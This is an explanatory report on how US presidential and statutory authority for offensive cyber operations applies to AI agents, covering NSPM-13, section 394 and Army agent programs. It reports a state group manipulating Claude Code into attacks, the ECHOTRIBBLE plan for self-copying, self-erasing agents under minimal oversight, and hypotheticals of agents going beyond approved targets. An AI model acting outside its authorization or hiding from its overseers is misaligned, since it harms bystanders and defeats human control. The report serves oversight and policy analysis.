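# Presidential Delegation of Authority for AI-Enabled and Machine-Speed Offensive Cyber Operations

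## How the United States approves offensive cyber operations

An offensive cyber operation is meant to disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate systems or data by acting in or through foreign computer networks. US Cyber Command, a headquarters under the Secretary of Defense, is responsible for most US military operations of this kind. In Iraq in 2017, US forces used cyber and space tools to disrupt communications at the enemy's main command post. The enemy moved to backup sites that the Americans had not known about, which exposed its whole command network to conventional strikes. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, described this operation in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* and expected such operations to become common.

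For years the White House kept most decisions on offensive cyber operations to itself, partly because an effect in one network can spread to others and partly because a foreign government may respond to an intrusion with one of its own. Since 2018 the President has been able to delegate part of this authority to the Secretary of Defense, who can delegate some of it to military commanders. That arrangement assumes that people plan and carry out the operations. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. Such agents can now do some of this work at machine speed, meaning in seconds or less, which is too fast for a person to approve each step. Whether the arrangement still works with AI agents depends on who may approve what, and under which law.

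### The chain of command and its orders

Military orders go from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to the commander of a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Cyber Command is a combatant command. Its commander directs subordinate headquarters, which direct the teams that carry out cyber operations. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President's senior military adviser, transmits orders but does not command the forces.

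The Department of Defense now also uses the name Department of War, and its officials' titles have changed to match. Katherine Sutton testified to the House Armed Services Committee in April 2026 as Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy, alongside General Rudd, the new commander of Cyber Command (Sutton 2026, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). The offices and their place in the chain are the same under either name.

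Congress set out this chain in a 2022 provision, now a note to section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. If the President determines that a foreign power is waging an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyber attacks on the government or critical infrastructure, the President may authorize the Secretary, "acting through the Commander of the United States Cyber Command", to operate against it in foreign cyberspace.

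The Secretary can also stop operations. In early 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia. The order did not apply to the CIA or the National Security Agency, which run their own programs against Russia, as KERO reported in *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia*.

Several documents carry a decision down the chain of command. The concept of operations is the written plan, with its risk estimates, on which an official bases an approval. One of these, the collateral effects estimate, rates the likely harm to systems or people other than the target. Planners also carry out deconfliction, a check that the operation will not disrupt other American or allied work. The Chairman then issues an execute order, at the Secretary's direction, to put into effect the decision to begin. Rules of engagement are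 directives that set the circumstances and limits within which forces may start or continue to fight. Neither the execute order nor the rules of engagement expand the authority of the official behind them, so a commander who writes permissive rules still cannot approve an operation that the President has reserved for himself.

### Permission to act, and permission for one operation

People in this field use "authorities" to mean two kinds of permission. The first is a legal basis for the military to operate in foreign networks at all. The second is approval of a particular operation, in which an official with the power to approve it authorizes its targets, effects, locations, time period and methods.

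Ney first addressed legal authority. Article II of the Constitution allows the President to direct the armed forces to serve important national interests, and the executive branch has long read that power to include force short of war in the constitutional sense. Congress has added support through statutes on cyber operations and broad authorizations, such as the 2001 law authorizing force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. These authorities do not settle whether a particular unit may enter a particular server at a particular time.

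According to Ney, Pentagon lawyers reviewing a proposed operation ask what the objective is, where the target is and whether the operation touches several countries, what the target system does, how the operators will get in, what effects they will cause, and whether those effects will reach civilians or public services. The lawyers then check the operation against the President's specific authorizations and against the general policy, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The answers to these questions are all available before anyone acts because people have already written the plan.

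Approval also protects operators from American criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes exceptions for law enforcement and intelligence agencies but doesn't mention the military. Ney argued that Congress could not have meant it to bind properly authorized military operations abroad. *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace* (Chesney 2020), a law professor's reading of Ney's speech, calls the statute poorly drafted on this point and agrees with his conclusion. The argument covers only properly authorized operations, so the limits of an approval matter in law as well as in policy.

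Delegation occurs when the President gives a named official the power to approve operations that the President would otherwise approve. Subdelegation occurs when the holder of that power passes it to someone lower in the chain of command. Pre-authorization is advance approval for a defined response if stated conditions are met, so nobody has to make a new decision at that point.

### What Congress affirmed in section 394

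Section 394 is the central statute on the military's authority to conduct cyber operations. It requires the Secretary to prepare forces for these operations and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them in defense of the United States and its allies. Congress passed a narrower version in 2015 that covered responses to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power. In August 2018 it broadened the statute to cover defense generally, with such responses as one example, and explicitly included secret operations. Congress also affirmed that the military may conduct cyber operations short of hostilities, or where no hostilities are under way, for purposes that include deterrence, force protection, information operations and "preparation of the environment", which in practice means gaining access and knowledge before a fight.

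The phrase "when appropriately authorized" in section 394 does not specify who must give the authorization. Congress also added a rule of construction stating that nothing in the section limits the Secretary's existing authority or authorizes a specific operation. A commander therefore cannot cite section 394 as approval for a particular operation.

On the Secretary's role the wording did move. In a 2011 defense act Congress had affirmed that the department could conduct offensive cyber operations "upon direction by the President". In the 2018 definition of a clandestine operation the phrase is "authorized by the President or the Secretary". The newer wording fits a Secretary who approves operations personally, though Congress did not say there which ones the Secretary may approve alone. Ney described the Secretary as directing operations "as authorized by the President and statute". On that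 view the Secretary still needs a presidential grant, and section 394 gives such a grant something firm to rest on. (A separate provision of the same 2018 act, section 1642, deals with campaigns of attack by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.)

### Military operations and covert action

Covert action is activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US role. A secret military cyber operation can easily fit this definition. Under 50 U.S.C. 3093, covert action requires a finding, which is the President's determination that the action is necessary. If the law treated these operations as covert action, delegating authority to the Secretary would be of little use, because the President would still have to make the finding.

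The statute exempts "traditional military activities" without defining them, and Ney explained that Pentagon lawyers look to the legislative history for the meaning. That history fits peacetime hacking poorly because the 1991 conference report tied the exemption to hostilities that were under way or anticipated, while much of Cyber Command's work takes place outside armed conflict.

Congress dealt with the problem in 2018. Under section 394(c) a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity". To qualify, an operation must meet three tests:

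- The President or the Secretary has authorized it.
- It is to stay secret, with the intent that it "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".
- It is part of an approved military plan in anticipation of hostilities or as the President or Secretary directs, or it defends against attacks or malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States or the department's systems, or it supports information-related capabilities.

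The secrecy test nearly repeats the language of the covert action statute, so Congress moved many operations that would otherwise look covert into the military category. The purposes are also broad, because the words "as directed by the President or the Secretary" could, on their face, cover most things a Secretary might order.

The exemption does not cover the CIA, whose operations to influence events abroad with a hidden American role still require a finding. It applies only to operations authorized by the President or the Secretary, so there is reason for every lower-level approval to trace back to one of them. Ney described his lawyers as analyzing whether each proposed operation fits the exempt category, so they cannot simply assume that it does. Congress still oversees exempt operations. The Secretary must brief the defense committees every quarter, and section 395 separately requires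 notice, within 48 hours, of what it calls sensitive military cyber operations.

### PPD-20: review at the White House

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in October 2012. Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, leaked the text, and *The Guardian* published it in June 2013. The directive defines a "cyber effect" as the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction of computers, networks, the data on them or the physical infrastructure they control. Spying in networks, which the directive calls cyber collection, falls under separate procedures even when it causes incidental effects, such as those needed to avoid detection. Under the directive, operations that cause effects outside government networks are defensive if they counter imminent threats or ongoing attacks or malicious activity,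 and offensive otherwise. Both kinds can involve breaking into foreign computers, so both can count as offensive cyber operations in the ordinary sense.

Under PPD-20, any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences" required specific presidential approval. These consequences included loss of life, significant responsive actions against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to U.S. foreign policy and serious economic impact on the country. An operation intended or likely to cause effects inside the United States also required presidential approval, except in emergencies. Unless an exception applied, the government had to obtain consent from any country where it expected effects or that hosted the American systems involved.

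The directive already delegated limited authority to the Secretary of Defense, who could order an "Emergency Cyber Action" without prior presidential approval when there was no time to get it. The action had to be taken in self-defense against an imminent threat or ongoing attack, to prevent loss of life or lasting national damage. It had to be nonlethal, no larger or longer than necessary, and unlikely to cause significant consequences. The Secretary had to coordinate with other agencies when practicable.

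Outside emergencies, proposals went through the National Security Council. In *Trump Eases Cyber Ops, But Safeguards Remain* (Breaking Defense, 2018), Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich, then a deputy director on the Joint Staff, described how they passed through a policy coordination committee, then a committee of deputies, and then a committee of principals, the heads of the departments. "In effect, anyone could stop the process at any point," he said. John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, later described the process he found as "frozen solid".

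### NSPM-13: delegation to the Secretary

In August 2018, the month Congress rewrote section 394, President Trump signed NSPM-13. The order delegated power to the defense secretary to disrupt or degrade an adversary's network or stop attacks under way, as The Day reported in *Trump gives the military more latitude to use offensive cyber tools*. In a September briefing, Bolton confirmed on the record that the Obama directive was no longer in effect, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript.

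Grynkewich still provides the most exact public account of how NSPM-13 works. He described it as a procedure by which the President can delegate authority mission by mission. Leaders first decide as a matter of policy that the military will have a role in a mission area. The President then grants some level of authority for that mission, and the level varies. Some things, he said, "are always going to stay at the presidential level". The Pentagon must still consult other agencies, but it now runs the consultation. Lawfare's *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* likewise says that the official who receives the authority makes coordination and approval decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make. Grynkewich expected the Secretary to pass authority on to combatant commanders, and thought it would be "a while" before it went much lower.

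Two further limits are public, but neither is precise. According to Chesney, observers already knew that the delegation focused on actions below the "use of force", or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic impacts. To decide whether an operation crosses the use-of-force line, Pentagon lawyers ask whether it causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. The second limit comes from Ney, who described "well-defined authorities" for "time-sensitive" operations. Chesney noted that this might make the delegation narrower than some had thought, but that Ney might have been describing only part of the framework, and that outsiders do not know how strictly the government defines "time-sensitive". That definition matters a good deal for machine-speed operations because nearly everything an agent does could look time-sensitive.

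Accounts agree on the defense secretary's role under the memorandum but differ on who else may use it. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity, in *Pentagon has prepared cyber attack against Russia* (2018), that it let both the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence approve retaliatory strikes, in certain cases without the White House. Representative Mike Gallagher and Senator Angus King wrote to President Biden that various agencies could use the process but that it principally served delegation to the Secretary (WisPolitics, *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*). These statements are compatible.

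The government has not released the text of NSPM-13. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a survey by a privacy group that sues for such documents, listed it as unpublished as of October 2025, and no release has come to light since. Presidents need not publish these directives in the Federal Register, although they have the same legal effect as executive orders and stay in force until a President supersedes them. Congress waited more than a year to see this one. Representative Jim Langevin, who had pressed for access, said after reading it that he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place", according to MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*. His statement carries some weight because he had read the document and belonged to the opposing party, but it does not describe the checks.

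### Revisions after 2018

The Biden administration reopened the memorandum, and the debate centered on whether case-by-case review was worth the delay. An unnamed source briefed on the review told CyberScoop that the government delegates no other kind of weapon in this way. Gary Corn, a former general counsel of Cyber Command, countered in CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops* that requiring the National Security Council to rule on each case means "basically undermining the objective of delegation". Former State Department and White House officials said in the same article that the benefit of involving other departments outweighs any delay.

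By November 2022 the Pentagon had largely prevailed, keeping key parts of its 2018 powers, according to anonymous officials cited in CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. In return, the White House would receive details of planned operations well in advance, and agencies could register objections through a "documented dispute resolution process". Cyber Command's record against Russian hackers after the invasion of Ukraine helped the Pentagon's case, though the source who vouched for that record gave no examples. The revised memorandum was then awaiting the President's review, and it is not publicly established whether he signed it or in what form.

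*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (Nextgov/FCW, December 2025) cited four people who said the second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 but cautioned that the plans could change. The White House released its new cyber strategy on March 6, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy*, 2026). No replacement for NSPM-13 has been reported since, so the 2018 memorandum, perhaps with the 2022 changes, probably still governs the Pentagon's operations.

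Trump restarted the numbering of these memoranda in his second term, so NSPM-11, on AI in national security, dates from June 2026, eight years after NSPM-13. Under it, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their organizations use AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A memorandum of August 2026 brings private companies into operations against transnational criminal groups under government direction, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, by the law firm Wiley, finds that the memorandum's review and approval process resembles that of NSPM-13 in many respects. But the memorandum is a separate grant of authority and does not change what the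 Secretary may approve for Cyber Command.

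## Which decisions an AI agent makes during a cyber operation

Carrying out an approved operation takes many smaller decisions. So far, people have made nearly all of them, either by writing fixed rules into a tool beforehand or by working at the keyboard during the operation. An AI agent could make many of these decisions itself, in the limited sense that its output, rather than a person's instruction, would determine what happens next.

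In an invented case, a foreign military unit directs attacks on American hospitals from one server, and the Secretary of Defense approves an operation to disable that server for two days. The table goes through six decisions in the operation. The government's detailed procedures are classified, so the middle column is reconstructed from public statements by officials such as Ney about approval and legal review.

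| Decision | Who decides in a human-planned operation | What an AI agent could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the target | Analysts identify a system, lawyers review it, and the approving official authorizes it | Which systems fit a description that people wrote before launch |
| Gaining entry | Planners propose a way in, lawyers review it, and operators carry it out | Which weakness to use, and what to try if the planned route fails |
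| Moving through the network | Operators choose each next system, within the approved places and methods | The whole route, including whose systems it crosses |
| Producing the effect | A commander gives the order, relying on the collateral effects estimate | When to act, how much to disable, and whether the damage is reversible |
| Spreading or not | Developers and planners set limits on copying before launch | Whether to copy itself, onto which devices and how often |
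| Ending | The approval sets a period, and a commander can order a stop | Whether it has met the goal, and whether to continue, withdraw or erase itself |

### One operation, decision by decision

If the plan gave the server's address, analysts would already have identified the target and the agent would have nothing to decide about it. But the plan could instead describe the server, for example as whichever machine sends instructions to the unit's attack tools. The agent would then have to examine the systems it finds and pick one. If the unit rents space on a commercial company's machine, that choice also determines which other customers lose service.

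A planned route into a network can fail if the owner has since updated a system or changed a password. Human operators would go back to the planners or use an alternative that the plan allows. An agent could choose an alternative in seconds, and that route might run through a supplier that nobody had reviewed.

Most of the choices come after entry, when each move toward the target is also a choice about whose equipment to use. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, on an Army plan for hacking agents: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He imagined an agent that goes through an American water utility because the enemy has placed control systems there, and disables the utility too. William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at the research organization RAND, compared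 such agents with young Marines, whom the military trusts with live rounds partly because they know enough about the world to hold back. He said that current public AI technology lacks that knowledge. Tests of hacking skill don't measure whether an agent knows what to leave alone.

People could most easily keep the decision to disable the server. It comes once, at a point planners can define beforehand, and a pause for approval would do the operation little harm unless the target is about to disappear. Without the pause, the agent would have to deal with anything the plan missed. For example, if it found that the server also ran a clinic's appointment system, which the collateral effects estimate did not include, it would have to judge whether the operation was still acceptable. It might also choose between cutting the server's connection, which the owners can restore, and erasing its disks.

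The developers of a conventional tool decide beforehand whether it can copy itself to other devices and under what conditions. An agent could judge case by case whether another copy would help. Each copy would then make its own decisions, and an order to stop would have to reach all of them.

When an agent decides whether an operation is over, it may also choose a new target. In the 2017 operation in Iraq, commanders had the authority to decide what to do about the enemy's backup sites. An agent whose goal is to keep the hospital attackers offline might treat their backup server as the next step in the same job, and so choose a target that is not in the plan.

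### Measured ability and speed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how well agents handle some of these decisions. It gives a model a goal inside a range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No publicly released model had finished it before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on it that month and has since built harder ranges.

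The hardest of these, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and automated protection on its machines. The designers did not build in a route to the goal, and they predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1, 2026, the Institute announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed in every run.

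The testers told the models to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research network and gave no hints about how. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the Institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The models made the decisions that the table places in the middle of an operation. People had chosen the target and defined success, and obtaining the password did not disable anything. The test is therefore strong evidence that an agent can find its own route through a network, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an agent would choose a suitable target or stop at the right time.

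Even the evidence on entry is weaker than the scores suggest. A mistake in the range's router let the models reach internal services directly, so they effectively began inside the network, though without any login. The Institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, the range lacked one of the standard Windows protections, and no human defenders were watching. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defense agency, cautioned that the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, which a foreign military network may well have. However, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the Institute expects the models can do more than it measured. The Institute noted that better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

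GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. Single steps can take seconds, but a whole operation of this kind usually lasts most of a day or longer, which leaves time for a person to approve a few major decisions, such as the move into a new network or the final effect. One supervisor probably could not approve every step, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That is probably too much to follow as it happens, even if the model read much of the text repeatedly. Pauses might also do more harm to an operation when defenders are hunting the intruder.

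Hackers have already divided the work roughly this way in a real operation. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had manipulated its programming agent, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organizations. According to *AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage*, a Grey Dynamics newsletter for intelligence professionals, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work over several days, and human operators approved escalations at key points. The agent found weaknesses, moved through the networks and sorted what it took by intelligence value. The percentage is Anthropic's estimate of what its own product did. Because the operation was espionage, it offers little guidance on how an agent would handle a destructive effect, but it does suggest that a state's hackers found they could keep a few human approval points and still move quickly.

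The US military's best-known claim about speed concerns analysis. In October 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of US Cyber Command, said that an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytic support officer six months, as Ceder reported in Military Times. Ceder's article does not identify the task or explain how anyone checked the agent's work, so the claim is better read as a commander's impression than as a measurement. Analysts' work goes into the plan that an official approves, so an agent doing that work could influence which server the plan targets even if it never touches a foreign network.

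### What Army Cyber Command says its agents do

In August 2025 the command was introducing GHOSTCREW, a tool for red teams, the soldiers who test the Army's defenses by attacking them. It predicted ways to attack and recommended responses, and operators made the final decisions, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten soldiers and civilians who build and train AI agents for jobs that the command's staff do, including developer, data engineer, host analyst (who examines individual machines) and exploitation analyst (who looks for ways into a target's networks). Within about 45 days the group had agents imitating human workflows, Eubank said in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. By then the command also had an agentic red team and 17 "agentic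 mission elements" that search the military's own network for intruders every day.

Eubank says the agents get the same kind of training as people. Each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, and it must qualify before it goes on a mission with a human watching, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. When an agent makes a mistake, people show it the right way and send it back for more training. The agents practice in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, before the command lets them into the Army's part of the Defense Department network. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* relays Eubank's statement in October that none "have strayed to this point." That is somewhat reassuring, but he was describing agents with narrow permissions on networks that the Army controls.

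On October 12, 2026, at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army, Eubank said, "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop." Strictly, a human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, but his other remarks are looser. In August he said that humans are "in and on the loop," according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, and a person on the loop can only watch and intervene. In October he added that every machine team checks in with its human team daily, MeriTalk reported. A daily check is a review of finished work, and an agent can take many actions in a day. His public statements are consistent with people approving each consequential action and reviewing the rest later, or with "in the loop" meaning supervision in general.

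In August he said that people were responsible for all risk and that the command had not yet let an agent accept any, DefenseScoop reported. He also said this arrangement is temporary. The command wants to reduce the guardrails step by step as agents prove themselves, and its governance board decides when an agent may do a task unsupervised.

Little of this public record concerns operations in foreign networks. Eubank said the command applies its agents to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", and exploitation analysis is part of offensive work. But his examples are mostly defensive, and none of the accounts describes an agent carrying out an attack abroad. The Army's public events and projects have also emphasized defense. In April it brought technology companies together to work through a hypothetical Indo-Pacific crisis and examine how agents could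 help fend off continuous cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The Army also planned to choose two companies in October for Project Griffin, which would automate responses on its own network.

Eubank said in August that his command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable ones that companies sell, because of their cost and the lack of AI governance. The Zero Energy scores are therefore weak evidence of what Lexington's agents can do. US Cyber Command, by contrast, is trying to adopt such models faster. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report based on three people familiar with the effort, describes an internal email from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. In it, he announced a joint task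 force to speed the deployment of these models on the two organizations' most highly classified networks. The agency's AI Security Center is to supply most of the expertise, and a Cyber Command officer is to lead the task force. The effort was prompted by the arrival of models, including Claude Mythos, that can find security weaknesses faster than the best human hackers.

Charles Moore, a retired officer and former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI tools were becoming essential to faster decisions in both offensive and defensive operations. The Decoder describes plans to deploy the models safely but does not establish that Cyber Command has used one in an offensive operation.

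### ECHOTRIBBLE

While Eubank was publicly describing human supervision, his command was looking for agents that would need very little of it. Army Cyber Command runs a program code-named ECHOTRIBBLE to build agents that find and disable targets in computer networks. Its partners are the command's technology center and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defense nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia. The program's official name is the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool.

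Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* reported that a public notice on SAM.gov, the federal contracting site, invited companies to submit white papers on July 16, 2026. The nonprofit's project page asks for a tool that needs only "minimal human oversight" and can run in the cloud, in networks that an adversary is contesting, and on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, cited documents that the command had circulated to possible contractors, including a set of answers to vendors' questions that describes the program as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

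The published slides and leaked documents address most of the decisions in the table. Operators would give the agent "predefined triggers" that set what to attack and where, and the agent would recognize the target and find its own way through the network. Neutralizing a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it, and the public accounts do not explain who would choose. In one example from the slides, the software starts on a laptop, searches the local network, and builds versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. When the work is done, the agent is supposed to erase itself, ideally before anyone notices.

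The Army also wants the agents to report back as little as possible and to hide any transmission they must make. This may limit human control more than the phrase about minimal oversight does, because a person cannot approve or stop a step without hearing from the agent, and an agent inside an air-gapped system may have no link at all. People would then have to set the triggers and limits before launch, and the agent would make the remaining decisions. In the invented hospital case, the commander might learn about the clinic's appointment system only after the operation had ended.

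A solicitation lists what the buyer would like, though, and commanders need not use every feature. The Army could require a human to approve each launch, or allow the tool only on isolated military networks. According to Tom's Hardware, the command and its technology center will set the rules of engagement. The command did not answer Biddle's questions, which included how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage.

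Nobody has publicly confirmed that a working tool exists. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on the nonprofit's public records, reports that companies submitted 65 white papers, five presented to an assessment team in early October, and the team picked one bid on October 8. Four days later, Eubank said that all work had a human in the loop. His statement is consistent with the selection because he was talking about current work, and ECHOTRIBBLE was still a proposal awaiting a contract. The June slides planned a prototype for about November 23, roughly six months after the start of work. If the six months began with the October selection instead, the prototype would be due in April 2027 at the earliest.

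## Whether approval given to human planners covers an agent's choices

An official who approves a cyber operation approves a plan that people wrote and lawyers reviewed. No published American law directly settles whether that approval still applies when an AI agent does something the planners did not foresee. The answer depends partly on the approval's wording and partly on whether an agent's choice of a target counts as a use of official power.

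### The elements of an approval

Approvals of real operations are secret, but Congress has published grants of authority that contain some of the same elements. In a 2023 provision, printed in the U.S. Code as a note to section 394, Congress allowed the Secretary of Defense to conduct "detection, monitoring, and other operations in cyberspace" against Mexican criminal organizations. The provision specifies who may act (the Secretary, in coordination with other departments) and against whom. It applies only if the organization is smuggling drugs, trafficking people or weapons, or doing something else illegal across the southern border. It doesn't identify any machine, limit the effects or set an end date. The Secretary or a commander has to fill in those details before a team can act.

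Suppose the Secretary uses this provision against a trafficking group that directs its shipments from a rented server in Mexico, and approves a Cyber Command team's use of an AI agent to disable the server for three days. The table breaks this hypothetical approval into its elements. The agent cannot change the approval, but its actions can produce a result different from the one the Secretary had in mind.

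| Element | What the approval says | What the agent could change |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One Cyber Command team, using one agent | It could copy itself or start other agents |
| Target | The server at a listed address | It could treat another machine as the server's replacement |
| Effect | The server stops responding, and its data stay intact | It could erase data or disable other services on the same machine |
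| Place | Mexico | It could follow the group's traffic into another country |
| Period | Any three days in the next two weeks | It could choose the moment, or carry on after the third day |
| Conditions | Low expected harm to others, and no effect on medical systems | It could act on facts that differ from those in the estimate |

Choosing the moment within the two weeks is plainly allowed. The harder cases arise when an agent works out for itself what the goal now requires. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how agents built on large language models break a goal into smaller goals and reorder them when circumstances change. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might plan surveillance and interceptions, then rearrange the plan when a new aircraft appears on radar, without waiting for a person to revise its tasks. Davidovic, a philosopher,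 argues from the way these agents work and from proposed military uses, not from tests of a fielded system.

### The server moves to a hospital

The agent enters the server in Mexico and finds it idle. The traffickers have broken into a machine at a hospital in a third country and moved their control software there. The hospital uses the machine to send laboratory results to its wards and doesn't know about the intrusion.

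The agent could disable the idle server, which the approval allows but which would achieve nothing. It could also stop and report, delete the traffickers' software from the hospital's machine, or shut the whole machine down. A human team that made the same discovery would probably call its headquarters before touching the hospital's machine. The agent might continue without asking, and lawyers would then have to decide whether the Secretary had approved what it did.

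An approval given to human planners could be read in three ways. On the tool reading, the agent is equipment, so the commander's approval covers what it does. On the named-target reading, the approval covers only the targets and effects it lists, and any other target the agent finds needs a new approval. On the officer reading, choosing a target is a use of delegated power, which only an officer who holds that power may exercise, including a civilian official such as the Secretary.

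### The agent as a tool

Commanders already use software that takes actions nobody selects at the time. A conventional tool might copy itself to every machine that passes a test its developers wrote, and it would be strange to say the test exercised the Secretary's authority. An agent may be a more complicated version of such a tool, since the commander chose to use it with some idea of how it would behave. Section 394 gives this view a little support, because its definition of a clandestine operation requires the President or the Secretary to authorize the operation but does not require them to choose each machine.

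If the agent is equipment, then the commander shut down the hospital's machine, much as a commander whose missile goes astray has hit the wrong building. But that doesn't establish that the Secretary approved the shutdown, since approval for a server in Mexico doesn't cover other places the equipment goes. To defend the shutdown, a lawyer would also have to claim that approving an agent means approving whatever it does in pursuit of the goal. That claim would cover the shutdown, because it cut off the traffickers, but the Secretary would then have had no reason to list an address, a country or a condition about medical systems.

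On a narrower and more plausible version, the approval covers variations within its terms that the Secretary could have foreseen from the plan. The agent could then choose when to act and perhaps which route to take through networks that the plan allowed. If the plan had warned that traffickers often hide on hijacked machines and that the agent would follow them, the Secretary would have accepted some of that risk. The condition about medical systems would still exclude the hospital.

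Davidovic argues that when an agent takes over initiative and interpretation, human judgment in that part of an operation no longer has much effect, which is a reason to doubt the comparison with ordinary equipment. A conventional tool does not interpret what its commander wants, and a reviewer can read the rule that determines how it spreads. With an agent, the reviewer knows the goal and the agent's past behavior, but not how it will apply the goal to a hospital nobody mentioned. Davidovic's claim covers only lethal uses of some agents. Disabling a criminal server is not normally lethal, though delaying a hospital's laboratory results could be.

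### Only the named target

On the named-target reading, it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent finds the new machine. This reading fits the legal review Ney described, in which lawyers ask questions about a particular target. Nobody asked those questions about the hospital's machine. The collateral effects estimate rated the harm from disabling a different computer, so it doesn't account for the laboratory results.

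Going beyond the named target could also remove legal protections. If neither the President nor the Secretary authorized an operation against the hospital's machine, the government would have difficulty claiming that this part of the work was exempt from the covert action rules, and the President would not have made a finding to cover it. Ney's argument about the federal hacking law would also be harder to make. These are inferences from the statutes and Ney's speech, and no court is known to have ruled on the point.

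It is harder to determine what counts as the named target. If the hosting company gives the traffickers' server a new address overnight, an approval that names the old address no longer fits, although nothing important has changed. The Secretary could avoid this by approving action against "the server that the group uses to direct its shipments". But that phrase also describes the hospital's machine once the software has moved there.

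The remaining elements then matter more than the target line. The hospital is outside Mexico, and its machine is a medical system. Deleting only the traffickers' software might not interrupt the laboratory results and so might meet the condition on harm, but the agent would still have acted in a country the approval did not cover. On this reading, the action has to satisfy every element, so a loosely written target line does not by itself authorize action against the hospital's machine.

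The main drawback of requiring a new approval is delay. If traffickers learned that each move forced the Americans to seek a new approval, they would move often. A person could probably consider one new target without ruining an operation that lasts most of a day. But an agent with no link home could not ask for approval, so it would have to stop.

The agent must also recognize when an action falls outside the approval. Agents can be built to decide when to seek human input, as Davidovic points out, but that decision also depends on the agent's interpretation. An agent that mistook the hospital's computer for the same server at a new address would not ask.

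### Choosing a target as delegated power

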